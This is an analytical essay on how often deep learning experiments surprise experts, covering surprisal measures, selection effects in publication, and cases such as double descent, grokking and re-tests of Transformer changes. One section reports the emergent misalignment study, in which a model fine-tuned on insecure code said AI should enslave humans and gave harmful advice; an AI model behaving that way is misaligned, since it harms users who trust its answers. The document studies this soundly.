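# How often deep learning results surprise experts: selection effects and the case for skipping experiments

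## What counts as a surprise, and how a rate of surprise is defined

Deep learning is the method behind most current AI systems. It trains a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, to do a task by adjusting those values using data. Researchers in the field learn much of what they know by experiment, and some of their best-known results went against what experts expected. How often this happens affects how fast AI research could go. Researchers could skip many experiments and act on their forecasts if results rarely surprised experts, but they would have to wait for the results if surprises were common. Any estimate of the rate of surprise depends on what counts as a surprise and what the number of surprises is divided by.

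### Experiments, routine runs and takeoff

A deep learning experiment usually compares two training runs. The researcher starts from a baseline with a known score, changes something (the data, the network's design, the size of the training steps), trains again, and measures the new score on examples the model did not see in training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from machine learning in general. The baseline was a simple text classifier with a log loss, a measure of error, of 0.432. An AI model proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two sets of predictions, and the error fell to 0.361. The procedure is the same for a large neural network, but training can take weeks.

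Many experiments are routine runs, which a researcher does to check, tune or compare, usually with a fair idea of the outcome and no plan to report it. Examples are trying five learning rates, or repeating a run with a different random seed to see how much the score varies by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave human experts and AI models open-ended research problems, with 40 hours of computing on one H100 (an Nvidia chip) per attempt. In the strongest human attempts they reviewed, the experts first measured the spread between repeated runs, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. The first measurement was routine, and nobody would write a paper about it. Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted the experts' final submissions by novelty, and 20% only followed an existing recipe. The share was probably higher among all the runs that led up to those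 submissions.

How long runs take matters most in a takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise quickly as a result. Forecasters study one version called the "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software fast enough to keep the process going on a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers in such a period might think of an idea and code it in minutes, but they could not train a large network that quickly. Bansal and colleagues describe a mild form of this already, in which ideas are quick and easy to produce but training is slow. More chips would help only partly because, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a bigger cluster allows more experiments in each round, whereas more time allows more rounds of learning from results.

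Suppose that each experiment takes a week and that its design depends on the result of the last. Researchers can then run only 52 experiments a year, however fast they think. If they could predict half of the outcomes well enough to skip those experiments, they would get through 104 steps in the same year. Accurate forecasting is of interest because it would save this time and free computing time for experiments with uncertain outcomes.

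### Forecasts and surprisal

A surprise is an outcome to which the forecaster gave a low probability before seeing it. The forecaster has to state the probability beforehand because people who know an outcome tend to think they would have expected it, and a researcher who reports surprise afterwards has given no number that anyone could check.

Forecasts seldom include numbers unless someone asks for them. In a controlled study in *Predictive Credit* (2026), 52 of 60 unprompted cases included the direction of a result, but only 1 included its size. When the experimenters asked for a full forecast, 59 of 60 cases included both. A forecast of direction alone is weak, because a gain a tenth of the expected size would still count as correct. Some research systems now require forecasts. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had an AI agent design algorithms for finding patterns in DNA. The agent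 had to write down a numeric prediction before each test and compare it with the result afterwards, which produces the kind of record needed to count surprises.

The usual measure of how improbable the forecaster thought an outcome is its surprisal. If the forecaster gave the outcome probability p, then

surprisal = −log₂ p,

in units of bits. *Examples of Surprisal* explains the scale with coins: two heads in two tosses have a surprisal of 2 bits, and twenty heads in twenty tosses have 20. An outcome that the forecaster thought 50% likely therefore carries 1 bit, a 10% outcome 3.3 bits and a 1% outcome 6.6 bits.

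The formula doesn't set a threshold for surprise. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) makes this point about surprisal in general, noting that s + 1 bits is more surprising than s bits, but whether s is "high" depends on the stakes and the observer. Anyone who counts surprises therefore has to choose a cut-off and state it. A 10% cut-off is lenient, since an event with that probability is only slightly more surprising than three heads in a row.

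Other measures of surprise don't require a stated probability. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) has separate classes for probability mismatch, for the distance between a forecast and an observation, and for how much an observation changes someone's beliefs. Bansal and colleagues, and Jaffe and Sherburn in one of their experiments, asked AI models for a single predicted score. We can compute the error of such a forecast, but we can't tell whether the outcome was a surprise without knowing how likely the forecaster thought an error of that size was.

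### Improbable, interesting and failed outcomes

Low probability is not quite enough. The American mathematician Warren Weaver drew the distinction in 1948 with a hand of bridge, an example that Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, take up. There are more than 635 billion possible hands of thirteen cards, all equally likely. Whichever hand a player receives was extremely improbable, and it surprises nobody, because some such hand had to come. For Weaver an outcome is surprising when its probability is small in comparison with the probabilities of the alternatives. His surprise index for outcome i is

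S_i = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / p_i.

The numerator is the probability that the forecaster should expect, on average, to have assigned to the actual outcome. If all outcomes are equally likely, the index is 1, however many there are. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives an example where they are not equally likely, the number of legs of a person picked at random. The index is about 1 for two legs and large for any other number. The statistician I. J. Good generalised Weaver's index in 1956. One of his versions equals the surprisal of the outcome minus the entropy of the forecast, where entropy is the surprisal that the forecaster expects on average.

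Two invented forecasts show how the measures differ. In the first, a researcher gives a 90% chance that a change improves the score, 8% that it makes no difference and 2% that it does harm. If it does harm, that is a surprise. The surprisal is 5.6 bits, Weaver's index is about 41 and Good's is 5.1 bits. In the second, the researcher thinks the score could be any of fifty values, each with a 2% chance. Whichever value comes up, the surprisal is again 5.6 bits, but the result is not a surprise, and Weaver's index is 1 and Good's is 0.

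Training scores have many decimal places, so every exact score is improbable, like every bridge hand, and a count of surprises has to use ranges. The simplest method is to ask for a 90% interval, a range that the forecaster thinks is 90% likely to contain the result, and count the results that fall outside it. This is close to a measure that Good favoured in 1988, the total probability of all outcomes no likelier than the one that occurred. Bunescu and Uduehi point out that when many outcomes have nearly equal probabilities, this approach can single out one that was hardly less likely than the rest. A forecaster with a very flat forecast will therefore record some "surprises" at the edges that are much like Weaver's bridge hands.

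In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman argue that an unexpected fact is surprising only to the extent that it also matters to the person concerned. For example, no reader could have expected their abstract to have exactly 190 words, but this surprises no reader. Their account fits ordinary speech, but for counting surprises it is better to keep probability and significance separate. Otherwise two people with the same forecast and the same result could disagree about whether a surprise had occurred merely because they cared about different things. Significance is covered by a second term, "decision-changing surprise", which means a surprise that alters what the researchers do next. An outcome can also be interesting without being a surprise, as when a laboratory trains a larger model, expects a record score and gets it.

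Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, defend a stricter notion, in which a surprising observation undermines the model a person has been using and suggests that something else is the cause. A score just outside a forecaster's 90% interval would hardly qualify, since the forecaster had allowed for a miss one time in ten. Results that experts later cite as surprises are probably closer to this notion than to the 10% rule, which counts any result outside the interval.

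Failure is common in research and often expected, so a project in which most ideas fail may contain no surprises. Suppose a researcher gives each of ten ideas a 20% chance of working, and two of them work. Each of the eight failures had a probability of 80% and a surprisal of about 0.3 bits. The two successes were more surprising, at about 2.3 bits each, but a 20% probability is still too high to count as a surprise under a 10% cut-off.

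### Calibration and the width of forecasts

A result can surprise one forecaster and not another, so a rate of surprise depends on the forecaster as much as on the field. It also differs from an error rate, because an expert who says in advance that an outcome is unpredictable, and then guesses wrong, has not been surprised. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results in the natural sciences, human experts were right only about 20% of the time. They had also rated how predictable each outcome was, and they were right on 80% of the questions they judged predictable and 5% of those they judged unpredictable.

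Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated outcomes occur. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 90% intervals will miss 10% of outcomes in any field, regardless of how much they know. Suppose an expert and a newcomer both give 90% intervals for the final loss of a series of training runs. The expert's intervals are about 0.2 wide, such as 2.9 to 3.1, while the newcomer's run from 2 to 4. If both are calibrated, both miss 10% of the results, so their surprise rates are identical. The expert's far greater knowledge shows only in the narrower intervals.

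The surprise rate also changes with the level of the forecaster's intervals, even if the forecaster has learned nothing. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, switching from 90% to 99% intervals makes them 57% wider and cuts the misses from ten in a hundred to one. An overconfident forecaster whose 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be will miss about 41 in a hundred. A surprise rate therefore means little without the level and width of the intervals. One way to account for both is to average the surprisal over all runs, which penalises needlessly vague forecasts as well as intervals that are too narrow. Good proposed a logarithmic score of this kind in 1952, and *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) lists it among the measures that forecasters have used to check weather predictions. Even a perfect forecaster cannot be certain of every result, because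 repeated runs of the same experiment differ. The error that remains is called the noise floor.

Suppose a researcher will adopt a change if the loss is below 3.0 and drop it otherwise, and the 90% forecast interval runs from 2.8 to 3.2. The result will rarely be a surprise, but the researcher still needs it to choose, because the interval is wide enough to include both outcomes. A low rate of surprise is a reason to skip experiments only where the forecasts are narrow enough to settle the decision. The rule for skipping must also account for how much harm a wrong choice would do.

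### A log of 100 runs

A hypothetical team wants to make a small language model cheaper to train. It keeps a research log of every experiment in the project, whatever the result. Before each of its 100 runs, the lead researcher writes down a 90% interval for the score.

The score falls inside the interval in 88 runs and outside it in 12. Nine of those 12 results don't change what the team does next. For example, a learning rate that the researcher was about to reject does even worse than forecast, or a repeated run scores slightly above the range. The other three results change the team's plans. A data filter that was expected to help lowers the score, so the team removes it. A new training schedule gives twice the expected gain, so the team moves up a test on a larger model. A saving that held in small networks vanishes in a bigger one, so the team abandons the method its project was built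 on.

| What counts | Number in 100 runs | Surprise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome outside the 90% interval | 12 | 12% |
| Surprise that changes the next step | 3 | 3% |
| Surprise that changes the project's direction | 1 | 1% |

All of these rates are correct. The 12% is the least informative, because a calibrated forecaster would expect ten misses, and chance alone would produce 12 or more in about 30% of such logs. The rate also depends on the divisor. If the 100 runs served only 20 decisions, the three surprises that changed a decision are 15% of decisions rather than 3% of runs. The run that colleagues will remember, and that may appear in a paper, is the one that ended the method, so we can't calculate a rate from a list of remembered surprises without correcting for selection.

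There are three competing views of what such rates imply. One is that surprises are common in deep learning, so researchers must run their experiments. Another is that the surprises people remember are not typical of the experiments they run, so researchers could skip many experiments. The third is that the rate of surprise matters less than the consequences of missing one, since a team that skipped all 100 runs would have kept building on a method that did not work.

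## The case that deep learning surprises experts too often to skip experiments

Some of the best-known surprises in deep learning came from experiments whose results experts would have predicted confidently and wrongly. This is the strongest argument for running experiments rather than predicting their results, because researchers who skipped every experiment whose outcome seemed clear would have missed some of those that taught them most.

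### Why researchers can't derive the outcome

Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will carry a load before anyone builds it, but researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a trained neural network will behave from its design, data and training settings. They know the rule for each small adjustment during training, but except in very simple networks they can't work out where millions of adjustments will lead. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier runs, help forecast a larger model's average error, but not how it will treat a user. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) say that researchers don't understand language models well enough to know what fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset, will do.

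Changes to a training run also interact. For instance, the best learning rate depends on how many examples the network processes at each step, so a researcher who changes one may have to change the other. Ten optional changes give 1,024 possible combinations. Testing each change alone takes ten runs, but a researcher can predict the combined result from those runs only if the effects are additive.

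Chance also affects results. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2025). His team was testing whether language models can describe their own habits, and repeating an experiment with the same data in a different order sometimes gave significantly different results. Behaviour can also change as a network grows or trains for longer, as in double descent and grokking, so a small or short trial run may be misleading.

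### Double descent

Statistics textbooks used to predict that a model's error on new examples would fall as the model grew, reach a minimum and then keep rising. The reasoning was that a model with too few adjustable values misses real patterns, while one with too many memorises its training examples, including their mistakes, and does badly on new ones. Practitioners already knew that very large networks often did well, and the textbook theory didn't explain why.

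Belkin, Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the textbook curve was only the first half of a longer one. Later that year, Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea on modern networks in *Deep Double Descent*. They gave 15% of the training images wrong labels and trained an image classifier at many widths. As the network got wider, its error on new images fell, rose to a peak around the size at which it could just fit all its training examples, and then fell again. They saw the same pattern over the course of training a single large network. In a translation task, some networks did worse when trained on more than four times as much data.

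Theorists can now derive the peak for linear regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose that there are n training examples, each with p independent, normally distributed inputs, and that the labels contain random noise of variance σ². If several sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, the method picks the smallest. The average error that the noise causes on new examples is

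σ² p / (n − p − 1) for p < n − 1, and σ² n / (p − n − 1) for p > n + 1.

With 100 examples, this error is about 1σ² for 50 inputs, 98σ² for 98 inputs and 100σ² for 102 inputs. It falls back to 1σ² for 200 inputs and to 0.1σ² for 1,000. When there are about as many inputs as examples, the weights have to be extreme to fit the noise. When there are many more inputs, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the set with the smallest weights is barely affected by the noise.

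Double descent would therefore surprise few experts today. It was surprising in 2019 partly because the field had forgotten earlier work by physicists, who described such a peak in test error in simple models around 1990. But researchers still can't calculate where the peak will fall for a deep network without some training runs, because the size at which the network can just fit its training data depends on how they train it.

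### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described small networks that learned to handle new examples long after they had learned their training examples. The researchers trained the networks on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, and tested them on the rest. In their main example, the network answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of handling the others until about 100,000 steps, and was close to perfect on them after nearly a million. A researcher who sees perfect scores on the training examples and chance-level scores on new ones usually concludes that the network has memorised its data and stops the run, which would have been a mistake here.

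Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards told *MIT Technology Review* in 2024 that they made the discovery after accidentally leaving some experiments running for days rather than hours. A run stopped at 10,000 steps, ten times as long as the network needed to master its training examples, would have shown almost nothing. A forecaster looking at the scores up to that point could not have told that stopping was a mistake unless they already knew such a delay was possible.

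Researchers have since explained much of it. Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned modular addition and found that it represented numbers as rotations round a circle, a mechanism that had formed gradually, well before the scores on new examples jumped. *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma and colleagues, 2023) argued that a network learns to memorise faster than it learns a general rule, but that memorising needs larger weights. Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, therefore favours the rule in the end. Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict new effects, which their experiments confirmed. For example, they predicted that a network would lose its general skill if they trained it further on a much smaller dataset. So a surprise can lead to a theory that makes later experiments more predictable.

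Grokking shows that cutting an experiment short can give a wrong answer that looks final. That doesn't mean researchers should run everything for longer. With the same compute, a team that extended every run a hundredfold could do only a hundredth as many, and most of them would presumably show nothing new.

### Emergent misalignment

The most recent of the three cases began when Evans's group wanted another example for its work on models that describe their own habits, and chose a model that writes insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw without warning about it.

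The planned test worked. The model rated the security of its code 15 out of 100. The researchers also asked it to rate its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values, and it answered 40. Jan Betley, who led the work, then tried harmless questions unrelated to code. In some of its answers, the model said that AI should enslave humans or suggested that a bored user could take expired medication. Evans told AXRP that he was sceptical at first and thought the training might simply have broken the model.

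The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. As a control, the team trained GPT-4o on nearly identical requests with secure answers, which left it almost unchanged. In another control, which Evans described in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the users asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. Most of the misalignment then went away, although the code was still insecure. The team's best guess is that fine-tuning made the model's whole assistant character more malicious, because a malicious assistant is more likely to slip flawed code to a trusting user.

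*Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, describes its finding as a coincidental discovery, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace experiments with forecasts. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the planned result, that the model would rate its code as insecure. The team would then have skipped the run and missed the finding, because nobody had asked about it.

The experiment could also have missed the effect if it had used a smaller model. In the supplement to the paper's Nature version, Betley's team reports almost no effect in GPT-4o mini and a stronger one in the newer GPT-4.1. Knowing about grokking, an earlier surprise, was little help in understanding this one. The team checked whether the effect was a form of grokking and found that it wasn't, since removing weight decay made no difference and training for longer didn't increase the misalignment.

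### What researchers predicted

Evans told AXRP that before publishing, his team had surveyed AI researchers and safety researchers, who "really did not predict this kind of thing". He told 80,000 Hours that it was "a little survey" in which the team asked people to predict the result without revealing that it was surprising. He also said he knew of no theoretical argument that would have led anyone to expect the result.

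This is first-hand testimony from the paper's senior author, and a survey taken before publication is better evidence than surprise reported afterwards. But Evans didn't report the number of respondents, the wording of the questions or the probabilities people gave, so we can't calculate a surprise rate from it. The team also chose the question because it already had a striking answer. Even if every respondent was wrong, the survey shows only how well they predicted one unusual experiment.

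After the result was published, Nature's referees disagreed about how surprising it was. They reviewed the paper under the title *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One called the step from insecure code to hostility towards humans very surprising. Another first described the effect as unexpected, but later argued that earlier work made it unsurprising, because researchers had already found a single internal feature that governs whether models refuse harmful requests. Betley's team replied that a "jailbroken" model, which stops refusing such requests, is different from one that gives harmful answers to harmless questions, and that its comparison of the two showed this. Both referees already knew the result, so neither opinion is a forecast.

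There is also some dispute about the size of the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. A reader commented that advice is much closer to the test questions than code is, so these results didn't establish the generalization from a distant topic that had made the original result famous. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that any single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions. The effect now seems real, but whether a forecaster who had expected "a little" misalignment was right depends on how the researchers measured it.

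### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of experiments

Better records exist for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best score any model would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists put it at 8.6%, and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had recorded probabilities below 10% in advance, so the result was a surprise for both under a 10% cut-off.

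These misses support the claim that experts have a poor sense of where the field is going, but they aren't failed forecasts of individual experiments. A benchmark record depends on thousands of experiments and on decisions about spending, staff and which models to release. An expert could predict the result of every run correctly and still guess far too low on next year's record by underestimating how many runs laboratories would pay for. The tournament organisers also had little reason to include questions with obvious answers, such as whether a tenfold cut in training data will hurt a language model.

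Forecasts of single experiments come closer to what skipping them would require. In some tests, experts predict which of two research ideas will score higher. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested AI forecasters on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The forecaster had to give the probability that a given dataset would make a given model significantly worse on one of these behaviours.

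Leading AI models forecast poorly when simply asked for a prediction. Such forecasts are usually scored by the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the effect occurred than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues then built a system in which one AI model inspects the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula combines those ratings with how often the behaviour appeared in earlier runs and how prone the model being trained was to it beforehand. This system scored 0.80 on models stronger than any it had learned from.

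The improvement is modest. Bad behaviour increased significantly in only about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who answered 22% every time would have a mean squared error of about 0.17, compared with the system's 0.134. Multiple-choice answers are also only a rough guide to how a model behaves in conversation. Still, the result counts against the strongest reading of emergent misalignment, which is that such effects can't be predicted. Less than two years after the discovery, a forecaster could do much better than chance without training the model.

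### Judgement as a product of experiments

However, Chen and colleagues fitted the system's formula to the results of fine-tuning 12 weaker models. Their forecasts depended on many earlier experiments, most of which showed no significant effect.

This fits Oliver Sourbut's argument in *You can't skip exploration*. Even the best reasoner in the world, he argues, inhumanly fast and with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would have to experiment to find out what it doesn't yet know. Better reasoning can improve the choice of experiments, but it doesn't replace their results.

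The argument depends on where research taste comes from. Sourbut describes taste as a collection of rules of thumb for proposing, refining and selecting experiments, which researchers learn by seeing how experiments turn out. Some of that experience can come second-hand, from textbooks or conversations with colleagues. Taste also goes out of date, because the field keeps changing and lessons from one kind of model only partly apply to others. A team that stopped running experiments would therefore lose some of the judgement it relied on to skip them.

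Thinking for longer is a weak substitute for running experiments. Suppose the quality of a researcher's ideas follows a bell curve, and the researcher can always recognise the best one. The best of 10 ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in ideas adds less than the one before, and real researchers can't always tell which idea is best. The calculation is too pessimistic in that it ignores how people build on their earlier ideas, but the returns to thinking probably still diminish until new results come in.

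Sourbut's argument applies even if surprises are rare. A routine run can show a researcher that their confidence was justified, and a team that never checks its forecasts can't know whether those forecasts are still calibrated. But this is a reason to run only some predictable experiments. A calibrated researcher who is 95% sure of a yes-or-no outcome should expect only about 0.3 bits of information from the run, compared with 1 bit when the odds are even. A random sample of predictable runs might be enough to keep the forecasts calibrated. An AI system might also acquire research taste from far fewer experiments than a person needs, or learn much of it from a large laboratory's logs of past experiments.

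### The missing denominator

Double descent, grokking and emergent misalignment show that confident experts can be wrong about things that matter. They don't show how often this happens, because a list of surprises leaves out the experiments that went as expected. Suppose researchers run 100,000 experiments in a year and ten become famous surprises. The rate of surprise is one in 10,000 if those ten are the only surprises, but about one in ten if there are a thousand unreported surprises for each famous one.

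## The case that remembered surprises are unrepresentative

A list of famous surprises is a poor sample of experiments because results get onto it partly by being surprising. This is a selection effect, which means we are more likely to see some cases than others for a reason related to what we want to measure. The size of the effect depends on how much more likely a surprising result is to become known than an expected one.

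### Three filters

Before a result can appear on anyone's list of surprises, a researcher has to write it up, a journal or conference has to publish it, and other people have to remember it. Many results are never written up. For example, a researcher who tries five learning rates will usually report only the best result.

Suppose a field produces 6,100 results, of which 100 are surprises. Researchers write up 30% of the surprises and 10% of the expected results. Reviewers then accept 80% of the surprises they receive and 20% of the expected results. A few years later, people remember 25% of the published surprises and 5% of the other published results.

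| Stage | Surprises | Expected results | Share that are surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 100 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| Written up | 30 | 600 | 4.8% |
| Published | 24 | 120 | 16.7% |
| Remembered | 6 | 6 | 50% |

Half of the remembered results are surprises, although the surprise rate was only 1.6%. Three moderate filters are enough to produce this gap. A surprise was three times as likely as an expected result to pass the first filter, four times as likely to pass the second and five times as likely to pass the third, which made it 60 times as likely to pass all three. The field also forgot 94 of its 100 surprises, so remembered results can exaggerate the surprise rate even when most surprises go unreported.

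The same reasoning gives a general correction. Let N be the number of results and p the true surprise rate. Let m be the chance that people end up remembering an expected result, and let a surprise be r times as likely to be remembered. On average, people will remember N·p·r·m surprises and N·(1 − p)·m expected results. If q is the share of remembered results that were surprises, dividing the first number by the second gives

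q/(1 − q) = r · p/(1 − p),

and therefore

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] / r.

N and m cancel out, so we don't need to know how many experiments researchers ran or how many they forgot. If half of the remembered results were surprises and r is 20, then p/(1 − p) is 1/20 and p is 1/21, or about 4.8%. With r = 60, as in the table, p is about 1.6%. p also depends on q, so if 80% of remembered results were surprises and r is 20, p is about 17%.

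No published study appears to have measured r in deep learning, so the formula shows how far the true rate could fall below the remembered one, but not what the true rate is. If r is 1, the two rates are equal. If researchers tend to dismiss surprises, for example by blaming them on a bug, r could be below 1, and the true rate would be higher than the remembered one.

The value of q is also a guess. Estimating it requires a sample of remembered results that weren't chosen for being surprising, and evidence of what experts expected beforehand. In a list compiled to show how surprising deep learning is, every result is a surprise, so q is 100% and no value of r can correct it. Surprises that changed researchers' decisions probably have a higher r than results that fell slightly outside a forecast interval, because they make better stories, so the two kinds need separate corrections.

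A laboratory could measure the first two filters if it recorded forecasts in its research log and later checked which results it had published. Suppose surprises made up 5% of the results in the log and 40% of those in its papers. Solving the formula for r then gives about 13 for the two filters combined.

### What machine learning reviewers reward

Publication bias means that novel, positive or striking results are more likely to be published. In machine learning, the usual complaint is that it favours methods that beat the best existing score. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers judge scientific worth by predictive performance, and that researchers quickly abandon methods that fall short because they don't expect to publish them. They admit that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for lacking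 competitive results.

Karl and colleagues want journals and conferences to publish more failures. They say a paper needs no element of surprise if its new method clearly works, but there is usually little sense in publishing a very predictable failure. Existing outlets for failures seem to apply a similar test. One workshop their paper lists showcases unexpected negative results, and a 2011 special issue of a data-mining journal was called *Unexpected Results*. Expected failures therefore have almost no outlet, even among people who want to publish failures.

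This doesn't mean that r is large. Suppose researchers make 1,000 comparisons between a new method and an old one. They correctly predict 700 failures and 200 gains, and are surprised by 50 gains and 50 failures. They publish 40% of all gains, 10% of the surprising failures and 1% of the expected failures. The published record then contains 100 gains and 12 failures, although three quarters of the comparisons failed. But surprises make up only 22% of the published results, compared with 10% of all results, which corresponds to an r of 2.6. The strong preference for gains in this example favours surprises only mildly, because most of the published gains were expected. Evidence of a bias towards positive results is therefore weak evidence of a bias towards surprising ones.

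Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) say in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that peer review also favours technical novelty, and that many papers credit a complicated new design for gains that came from somewhere else. Their best example is a study by Melis and colleagues of a series of published improvements in language modelling. When Melis's team tuned every network equally well, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. A well-tuned network beating a badly tuned one should surprise nobody, though it would be surprising if a new design had beaten the old one by a wide margin. A reader who relies on the titles of such papers will overestimate how often new ideas produce unexpected gains.

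Another practice makes published results look less surprising than they were. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu et al., 2019) describes how researchers form a hypothesis after seeing a result and present it as though they had held it all along. A common version is "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method of training a network. Students try one change after another until the score improves, and then come up with an explanation. The published paper presents a successful prediction and leaves out the failed attempts, which makes the field look more successful than it is. It also hides any surprise the students felt when the change worked, so we can't estimate q by counting the papers that report surprise.

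Gencoglu and colleagues propose that reviewers accept or reject a paper based on its hypothesis and experimental design, before anyone has run the experiments. The accepted papers would then be a fair sample of the proposed experiments, whatever their results. That sample would still leave out routine runs, such as trying five learning rates, because nobody would submit a proposal for them.

These three papers are arguments by insiders, supported by examples. Lipton and Steinhardt say they don't claim to give a full or balanced view, and Gencoglu and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how much of the bias comes from authors and how much from journals. The three papers make it plausible that machine learning has strong filters, but they give no ratio to put into the formula.

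### Re-tests of published gains

There are better numbers on the related question of how many published gains hold up when another team tests them under equal conditions. Changes that gave no gain in the original experiments mostly went unreported. Judging new methods only by the published gains, a mistake called survivorship bias, would therefore make them look better than they are.

Several re-tests concern the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a wide range of proposed changes in one codebase and compared them with a standard network of 223 million parameters, using the same training settings for nearly all of the networks. Of 51 variants, 15 finished pre-training with a lower error than the baseline, a few by margins small enough to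 be chance. Most of the useful changes were small, made the network larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

The team checked two obvious objections. The first was that it had implemented the changes badly, so it contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. All six who replied confirmed that the team's implementation was correct. The second was that each change needed its own training settings, so the team tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the team's first attempt, and the best still fell short of the baseline. Some of the other variants might have done better with more tuning, since the team tried this with only one design.

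Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 other changes on a network with 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each version by its average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. To estimate the noise in this score, they first trained the baseline three times with different random seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.21 percentage points. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below, and seven fell in between. Only two of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and one of those two methods repeatedly broke down in training at 3 billion parameters.

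Noise can easily make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose a researcher tries 20 changes that have no effect, trains each version once and reports the best. With a standard deviation of 0.21 points between runs, the best will appear to beat the baseline's true score by about 0.4 points on average. A second team that tests this change will probably find no gain, even if both teams work carefully and honestly.

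The count of two out of 19 may be too low, however. Zhao and colleagues tested seven promising changes at 3 billion parameters, including five of the six that had beaten the baseline by a clear margin. All seven beat the baseline at that size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team trained each version only once and compared them all with the same baseline run, so one unlucky baseline could account for part of every gain. Still, the margins are several times the noise measured in the smaller network, and some of the gains that failed the strict test were probably real.

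The number of surprises in these results depends on what the forecaster expected. Someone who took the original papers at face value and gave each change a 95% chance of a clear gain would have been surprised by 13 of the 19 outcomes. Someone who knew the earlier study could have used its 29% success rate for every change and expected five or six gains, close to the six that Zhao and colleagues found before correction. Under a 10% cut-off, that forecaster would have recorded no surprises, because a gain had a 29% chance and no gain had a 71% chance. The close match is partly luck, since the two studies used different measures and standards for a gain. Still, a base rate from one neutral re-test would have predicted the results much better than trust in published claims.

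Narang and colleagues did not have such a base rate. They wrote that they were surprised to find so few changes that helped, and that their results largely contrasted with those in the original papers. A selective record can therefore create real surprises by giving experts false expectations that a later experiment overturns. This complicates the argument for skipping experiments. It suggests that better records would make deep learning more predictable, but also that experts who rely on existing records can be confidently wrong about an ordinary comparison.

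Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) found a similar result for image generators in *Are GANs Created Equal?* They compared seven types of generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each type on each of four sets of images, and found no evidence that any of the newer types consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper. With enough tuning, most types reached similar scores, and a supposedly worse type could beat a better one if it was tuned more.

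That conclusion is a little stronger than the scores support. After the search, the Wasserstein GAN, one of the newer types, had a better average score than the original GAN on all four datasets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 compared with 6.8, where lower is better) but large on photographs of faces (41.3 compared with 55.0). So at least one published gain may have been real, although its size depended heavily on the data.

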